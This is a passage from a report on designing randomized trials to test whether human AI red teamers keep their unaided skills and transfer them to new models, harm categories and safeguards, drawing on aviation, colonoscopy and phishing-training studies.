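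The study shows that these pilots had weaknesses without the automated systems, but it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because it has no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group with less automation. Some may date from the pilots' original training.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Haslbeck and Hörmann found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. They conclude that automation erodes fine control of the airplane. This need not contradict the earlier study, which counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. A red-teaming program might therefore record how recently people have worked without a tool, not just how many years they have been red teaming.

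### Changes that a before-and-after study cannot separate

Suppose Teresa succeeds in 40 percent of unaided attempts in March, and her company then gives her a suggestion tool. In September, the company takes the tool away for a day, and she succeeds in 25 percent. The tool may have weakened her skill, but the developer may also have strengthened the chatbot over the summer. If the company gave her the tool because she did well in March, regression to the mean could also explain part of the drop.

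The company could compare Teresa with similar colleagues who never had the tool. If they fell from 40 to 30 percent over the same months, the company could attribute 10 points of her drop to whatever affected everyone and the other 5 to the tool. This assumes that if Teresa had never had the tool, she would have changed by the same amount as her colleagues, which is more plausible for large groups chosen at random than for one person.

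A US study of AI in colonoscopy had such a group. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 veterans' facilities received AI in a randomized rollout, while 97 others did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the rest, a relative gain of 4.9 points before adjustment for other differences. But these results measure how doctors did with AI available. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, said it was still an open question whether experienced doctors would get worse at finding growths on their own. Turning the AI off for a few days at the 42 facilities and comparing their results with the other 97 would have tested this much better than the Polish comparison did.

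### Feedback and change in these jobs

The jobs in these studies differ from red teaming in what people do, how they learn of their mistakes, and how quickly the task changes.

| Study | Task | Feedback | Rate of change | Question it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Building and testing a chatbot | Immediate, but only on what the educator thinks to try | Depends on what new users do | None directly, since the template stayed and nobody took a later test |
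| Ho and colleagues | Spotting a fake email during other work | Only after a click | A new email each month | Whether skill lasts when the target changes, and weakly whether it lasts over time |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Searching images for growths | Little or none after a miss | Very slow, though the patients vary | Whether skill lasts when the aid is gone |
| Casner and colleagues | Flying, navigating and diagnosing faults | Instruments reveal many errors to a pilot who checks | Slow | Whether skill lasts when the aid is gone, after years of use |

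The feedback in red teaming is most like that in endoscopy. A red teamer can see when an attempt succeeds, but if she finds nothing, she usually can't tell whether the model is safe or she missed something. She might therefore not notice her unaided skill slipping, whereas a pilot who flies to the wrong place will normally find out.

Of the field studies, those on phishing training are closest to red teaming in how quickly the target changes, but red teaming is probably harder than the comparison suggests. AI developers fix the failures that red teams report, whereas nobody redesigned the fake emails in the phishing studies to defeat what employees had just learned.

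## How a red-teaming program could test persistence and transfer

Published studies don't follow trained red teamers long enough to show whether their skills last, so a company that wants to know will have to run its own trial. It can borrow methods from medicine, education and recent trials of AI tools, though nobody has yet tried the full combination on red teamers.

### Four kinds of practice

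The company would first ask each new recruit to make ten attempts on a practice model without any aid. It would then assign the recruits at random to four groups:

- The constant-aid group practices with risk categories, worked examples and suggested prompts in every session.
- The faded-aid group starts with the same aids and loses one of them at each later session.
- The unaided group practices for the same number of hours with no aids.
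- The no-practice group gets the same briefing, then spends those hours on an unrelated task.

The practice groups should get equal hours rather than equal numbers of attempts, because the company pays for hours. If an aid lets people make more attempts in that time, the extra attempts are part of its effect.

Comparing the constant-aid group with the unaided group shows whether the aid helped or hindered learning, and comparing it with the faded-aid group shows whether withdrawing the aid gradually made a difference. But if all three practice groups score the same, they may have learned equally well or not at all, so the trial also needs a group that doesn't practice. The experiment in *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* included an untrained group for this reason. One kind of training beat no training on three of five types of question but made no reliable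 difference on the other two, so a tie between kinds of training on those two could have meant that none of them worked.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. In a trial of fewer than 500 people, researchers should then randomize separately within each skill level, so that one group doesn't get most of the experts by chance. It also recommends interfaces that differ only in the aid. The unaided group might see the same screen with the suggestion panel switched off, so that an effect of the layout isn't mistaken for an effect of the suggestions.

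Everyone should also have the same time limits, pay, reporting form and basic instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without knowing what instructions the red-teamers received, so the company should publish or at least describe those instructions. Worked examples count as an aid in this trial, so the briefing that every group gets must not include them.

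Some people in the constant-aid group will ignore the suggestions, and others will paste them in unread. The main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group, because the company can decide which aids to offer but not how people use them. Fan recommends measuring actual use from the logs as well, which could suggest an explanation for a result but not prove it.

### Tests now and later

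A third of each group takes its test right after practice, another third after 30 days and the rest after 90 days. Each person takes the test at only one delay because the test is also practice and could improve later scores.

At the test, everyone makes ten attempts without the aid and then ten with it. The unaided attempts come first so that people can't copy ideas the aid has just given them. Every group follows this order, so comparisons between groups remain fair. However, the gap between a person's aided and unaided scores includes any effect of warming up or getting tired. A company that mainly wants to measure that gap should randomize the order instead.

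People who practiced without the aid should also take the aided test, after a short introduction to the tool. If they do as well as the constant-aid group, red-teamers don't need hours of practice with the tool.

Participants in the Korean study of stereotypes averaged about four attempts in 45 minutes, so ten attempts could take nearly two hours. The company can shorten the test by limiting the length of each conversation, as long as the limit is the same for every group and at every delay.

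People may also practice between sessions or use an aid they are not supposed to have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI risks in chemistry and biology, warns that participants without AI may use it after hours or hear about the task from other participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. They suggested scheduling groups at different times, restricting which websites participants can visit, and offering an amnesty at the end so participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.

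### A frozen model and one change at a time

One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned a study on a publicly available model, then noticed that it was refusing many more requests. The earlier version was no longer available. In a red-teaming trial, evaluators could easily mistake the effect of such an update for participants forgetting their skills.

The company therefore needs to save a frozen copy of the practice model, including its hidden instructions, filters and settings. It should also freeze the suggestion tool and any automatic judge. When participants find a serious weakness, the developer can fix the public product without changing the frozen copy.

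The 90-day test also has to cover new targets. Each participant would attempt the practice target and one other, chosen at random from the last four rows of this table. Half would start with the practice target and half with the other.

| Target | Model | Harm category | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice target | Old | Old | Old |
| New model | New | Old | Old |
| New harm | Old | New | Old |
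| New safeguard | Old | Old | New |
| Everything new | New | New | New |

Testing the changes separately and then together shows which one hurts red-teamers' performance and whether the combination is worse than each change alone. People may be able to cope with a new model or a new filter, but not with both at once.

The company can't easily change the model without also changing a safeguard, because refusal training is part of the model. It can put the same filter around the old and new models, but it can't make them refuse in the same way. It should therefore define a "new model" as one with its own refusal training, and a "new safeguard" as a separate filter added to the old model.

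The program should first run a pilot with a few beginners and a few experts, because a target can be too hard to show differences in skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people security challenges, half of them with AI and half without. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Novices with AI completed the easiest challenge 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. For people with technical skills, the difference was 5 points. Most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but a trial with only the hard challenges could not have shown even these tentative differences.

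If almost nobody in the pilot can break a new safeguard, the company can test people on a weakened version and give credit for partial progress. It may still want to include the real version, since its customers will use that one. Most people will probably score zero on the real version, but that would not be evidence that the training failed.

### Measures beyond the success rate

The company should choose one main outcome before the trial starts. A sensible choice is the difference between the constant-aid and unaided groups in their success rates on the practice target after 90 days, when both are tested without aids. With four groups, three delays and several targets, some differences will look impressive by chance, and a company that chooses its main outcome afterwards will be tempted to pick one of them.

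The judges who score the conversations should not know who wrote them, which group the person was in or when the test took place. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the material, having several judges score some of the same items, and setting a minimum level of agreement among the judges in advance. Participants can't be kept from knowing their group because they can see whether they have an aid, but the company can at least avoid telling them which group it expects to do best.

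Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target. The company would have experts check a random sample of conversations from each one, including apparent failures. The formula for judge error given earlier can then run in reverse:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, the judge recognized 90 percent of real successes on one system and counted 30 percent of failures as successes, which turned a true rate of 50 percent into 60 percent. On the other system, the shares were 76 and 16 percent, which turned the same true rate into 46 percent. The formula gives 50 percent for both: (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) for the first and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) for the second. In practice, the company would have only estimates of the judge's accuracy, so the corrected rates would be less certain than they look.

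False alarms matter most on well-protected models. Suppose 2 percent of attempts succeed, and the judge counts 90 percent of these as successes, along with 3 percent of the failures. More than half of the apparent successes would then be false alarms, so experts should check every success the judge reports.

The judges should score severity separately, perhaps on a scale from 0, for a harmless reply, to 4, for a reply that could lead to serious injury, with an example for each level. To measure variety, they can group successes that expose the same weakness and count the groups. The company should also record how long each attempt took and whether the red teamer recognized her own successes.

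The log needs to contain every prompt, including the failures, and every suggestion the aid made. The company can then estimate whether someone working on a new target reused an old prompt, adapted it or wrote something new. Deng and colleagues used a computer model to turn prompts into lists of numbers and measured how far apart the lists were. The company could use the same technique to compare each new prompt with the closest one in the person's practice log or among the aid's suggestions. A distance near zero would indicate reuse, and a moderate distance would suggest adaptation.

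Such measures can count an old idea in new words as new. Fan tried an automatic shortcut on a different task, sorting descriptions of work by the kind of thinking the work required. Two people agreed well with each other (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but much less with the shortcut (κ = 0.49). A red-teaming program should first have people classify a few hundred prompts, then check whether the distances give similar answers.

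The company can also rerun all the successful practice prompts word for word on the new target to roughly estimate how much success reusing old prompts alone could produce.

### The share of the training gain that transfers

A single number can summarize how much of a training gain carries over to a new target. Let T be the success rate of trained people and U the rate of people who had no practice. Then

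transfer share = (T on the new target − U on the new target) / (T on the old target − U on the old target).

Subtracting the untrained rate allows for any difference in difficulty between the targets. A share of 0 means training gave people no advantage on the new target, and a share of 1 means it gave them the same advantage as on the old one.

*Effect of facial emotion recognition learning transfers across emotions* used a similar index in experiments that trained people to recognize expressions. It divided the improvement in each test condition by the improvement during training. In one experiment, the index for the trained expression was about 90 percent when people saw it for 950 milliseconds, but only 8 percent when they saw it for 50 milliseconds. One result in another experiment was 178 percent, so the index can exceed 100 percent. The researchers didn't calculate the index for a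 third experiment because its training effect was small, and dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless results. A red-teaming program should also omit the index when the training effect is small.

Suppose that on the old model, trained people succeed in 42 percent of attempts and untrained people in 30 percent. On the new model, the rates are 15 and 12 percent. In percentage points, the transfer share is

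(15 − 12) / (42 − 30) = 3/12 = 25 percent.

In log-odds, which an earlier section used to picture skill loss, the gain on the old model is

ln(0.42/0.58) − ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.323 + 0.847 = 0.525,

and the gain on the new model is

ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.735 + 1.992 = 0.258.

The share is now 0.258/0.525, or about 49 percent. The same four success rates can therefore give a transferred share of roughly a quarter or a half, depending on how it is calculated.

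The two scales treat hard targets differently. A gain of three percentage points counts the same on the percentage-point scale whether people start at 12 percent or 50 percent, but on the log-odds scale it counts for more at 12 percent, where there are fewer successes to begin with. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many extra failures its training will find per hundred attempts. Log-odds are better for testing whether people kept their skill on a harder target, although they don't completely remove the effect of difficulty.

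Either choice is defensible, but the company has to make it before seeing the results. Otherwise, people can report whichever figure suits them, 49 percent to defend the course or 25 percent to argue for cutting it. The report should also give all four success rates so that readers can calculate the share on either scale.

### How many people the trial needs

Ten attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by ten people, since a skilled person will tend to succeed repeatedly. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test both eyes of each patient, or many patients at each clinic. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for the number of observations. Dividing it by the number of attempts per person gives the number of people in each group:

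N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, k is the number of attempts per person, and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent, and if it is 1, each person either always succeeds or always fails. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one.

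With success rates of 40 and 30 percent, ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the first part of the formula is 7.85, the second is 0.45/0.01 = 45, and the third is 2.8/10 = 0.28. Multiplied together, they give about 99 people per group. With rates of 15 and 12 percent, the second part becomes 0.2331/0.0009 = 259, and the trial needs about 569 people per group. The number rises so much because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which has fallen from ten points to three.

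More attempts per person would help little. With 50 attempts each instead of ten, the first comparison would still need about 76 people per group, and no number of attempts could bring that below about 71. The correlation between a person's attempts matters more. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the trial would need about 162 people per group with ten attempts each. The 0.2 is an assumption, so the company should estimate the correlation in its pilot.

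A program that tests four groups at three delays would need 12 sets of 99 people, or 1,188 in total, to detect a ten-point difference between any two sets on the practice target. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000. A company with a limited budget could begin with the constant-aid, unaided and no-practice groups and test them only at 90 days. This would take about 300 people, but the company couldn't measure how much skill they had lost since practice ended.

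Slow forgetting would be hard to detect even in the larger trial. *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimates that people lose half their gain in accuracy in 6.5 months. If red teamers forgot steadily at that pace, a 12-point gain would shrink by about one point in 30 days and three points in 90. Detecting the three-point fall, from 42 to 39 percent, would take nearly 1,200 people per group. Red teamers may forget faster than that, but a trial with 100 people per group could reliably detect only a large loss. If a company has to drop one of the delayed tests, it should drop the 30-day test.

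Estimating the transfer share would take even more people. With 99 people per group and the rates in the worked example, the estimated gain on the new model would be 3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 8. Even if the company knew that the gain on the old model was exactly 12 points, the interval for the share would run from about −17 to 67 percent, so a trial of that size could not distinguish almost no transfer from substantial transfer.

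These calculations may also be too optimistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends allowing a 0.5 percent risk of a false alarm for new claims about AI, instead of 5 percent. That would raise the number of people needed per group from 99 to about 168. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that such formulas need care when samples are small or successes are rare, and suggests simulating the trial on a computer instead.

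Testing everyone before training reduces the number of people needed, because it lets the company adjust for how good they were to begin with. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for this reduction. If the correlation between people's underlying skill before and after practice is 0.8, the 99 people per group would fall to about 67 and the 569 to about 383.

### What a small expert team can do

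A company with 12 expert red teamers can't run this trial on them. With two groups of six people making ten attempts each, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 39 percentage points, such as 69 percent against 30 percent. The true minimum is probably larger because the formula underestimates it for such small groups. Experts also can't serve as a no-practice group because they have practiced for years.

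Twelve experts can still provide useful evidence if each works both with and without the aid, because the company can then compare each person's results under the two conditions. If the experts' performance relative to one another is the same with and without the aid, the test could detect a difference of about 15 points instead of 39. Half the experts should start with the aid and half without it. The two halves of the test should cover different harms, so that nobody can reuse the aid's suggestions when working without it.

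This design shows how much experts depend on an aid now, but not what the aid has taught them, because they can stop using a tool for an afternoon but can't unlearn earlier training. To study training, a company with a small team could recruit beginners from outside or join a pooled trial.

Suppose ten companies each contribute 20 new red teamers and randomly assign half to practice with an aid and half without. Together they would have 100 people per group, enough to detect a difference between success rates of 40 and 30 percent. Each company would compare its two halves on its own model, so neither group would benefit if some companies' models were easier to attack. The companies would then combine their ten differences in success rate. They would need to share only the numbers of people, attempts and successes, not any prompts.

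METR (2026) suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund for trials, which dedicated teams would run about twice a year instead of for every release. It cites a trial that tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory biology. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks that participants worked. Red teamers don't need a laboratory, so their trials should cost less, but several new models will also come out during a trial with a 90-day delay.

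*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense in studies of this kind, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behavior. This is good advice for a team of five. Watching them work without the tool might show that they stop testing alternatives after the first refusal, which a success rate would not reveal. But a company choosing between two expensive courses needs to know whether a course raises the success rate by ten points or not at all, and a description can't show that. As a compromise, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends running the small study and stating plainly what it was too small to show.

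### Dropout, distress and confidentiality

If one person in five doesn't come back after 90 days, the company must recruit about 124 people per group to finish with 99. Recruiting extra people doesn't solve the whole problem, because those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 80 people in the constant-aid group would succeed in 40 percent of attempts, and the other 20, who never learned to work well without the tool, would succeed in 10 percent. The group's true success rate is 34 percent, but if those 20 don't come back, the company will measure 40 percent.

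The company can reduce this bias by paying most of the fee at the final test and asking people who leave why. It can use scores from the first test to check whether weaker people left one group more often than another. If they did, the company should report how the result would change if everyone who left had done badly.

Red teamers may also leave because the work upsets them. Deng and colleagues note that long sessions can cause distress and psychological harm. Before anyone joins a group, the company should describe the kinds of harm involved and let people decline any of them. If people could decline only after joining, the groups would no longer be comparable. Sessions should be short, with breaks and access to a counselor, and anyone who stops early should still be paid for the time they worked.

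Losing skill is another possible harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it among the adverse effects that researchers should look for in every group. If the constant-aid group ends up worse at working alone, the company should offer that group the better training after the trial.

The trial would also produce a detailed record of how well each employee works without help. Fan, who proposes similar records for students, says that the people who grade the students should not control the data and that nobody should use the results for high-stakes decisions about individuals. In a company, that means keeping individual scores from managers and deleting the scores after a set time. This protects both the staff and the trial, because employees who expect their managers to see their unaided scores have a good reason to practice in secret.

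Security concerns limit what a red-teaming company can publish. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published at all because of proprietary or security concerns. One researcher complained that AI companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. The company can withhold every prompt and still publish the instructions, time limits, group sizes, and dropout and success rates. It can also register its plan with an outside body before the trial, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

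### Decision rules

The company should decide beforehand what it will do about each likely result. It also has to set the smallest difference worth acting on. The table uses five percentage points as an example, but a company with an expensive course might require a larger difference.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| People do much better with the aid at every delay, and it will always be available | Keep the aid permanently and judge people by their aided results |
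| The faded-aid group beats the constant-aid group without the aid by at least five points at 90 days | Withdraw aids gradually during training |
| The unaided group beats both aided groups by at least five points without the aid | Train people without the aid, even if they will use it later |
| Trained people's advantage on the frozen model shrinks by at least five points between the first test and day 90 | Offer refresher sessions before day 90 |
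| The advantage survives on the frozen model but mostly disappears on the new one | Retrain people at each major release |
| No practice group beats the no-practice group on the practice target | Change the course, after checking that the target wasn't too hard |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, an aid may be worth using permanently but teach beginners poorly, in which case the company would train people without it and give it to them afterwards.

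The true difference could be larger than five points even if the trial finds a smaller one. A company that wants to keep constant aid because it is cheaper than fading should have good evidence that the constant-aid group falls no more than five points behind. With success rates near 40 percent, that would take about 332 people per group, according to Rutterford and colleagues' formula for this kind of question. With only 99 per group, the company often wouldn't know whether the gap is that small, and it could reasonably choose the cheaper option on cost alone.

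The rule about retraining needs one more check, since trained people may lose their advantage on a new model either because their methods no longer work or because practice makes little difference on that model. The company could give a few dozen beginners a day of practice on the new model. If they do clearly better than people with no practice, retraining is probably worthwhile. If they don't, the company would do better to look for new tools or specialists, although a group that small would miss a modest benefit.

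The company could check whether training helps people learn a new model faster by giving trained people and beginners another 20 attempts and comparing their later results. If the trained group pulls ahead, it needs only a few hours with each new release instead of repeating the whole course.
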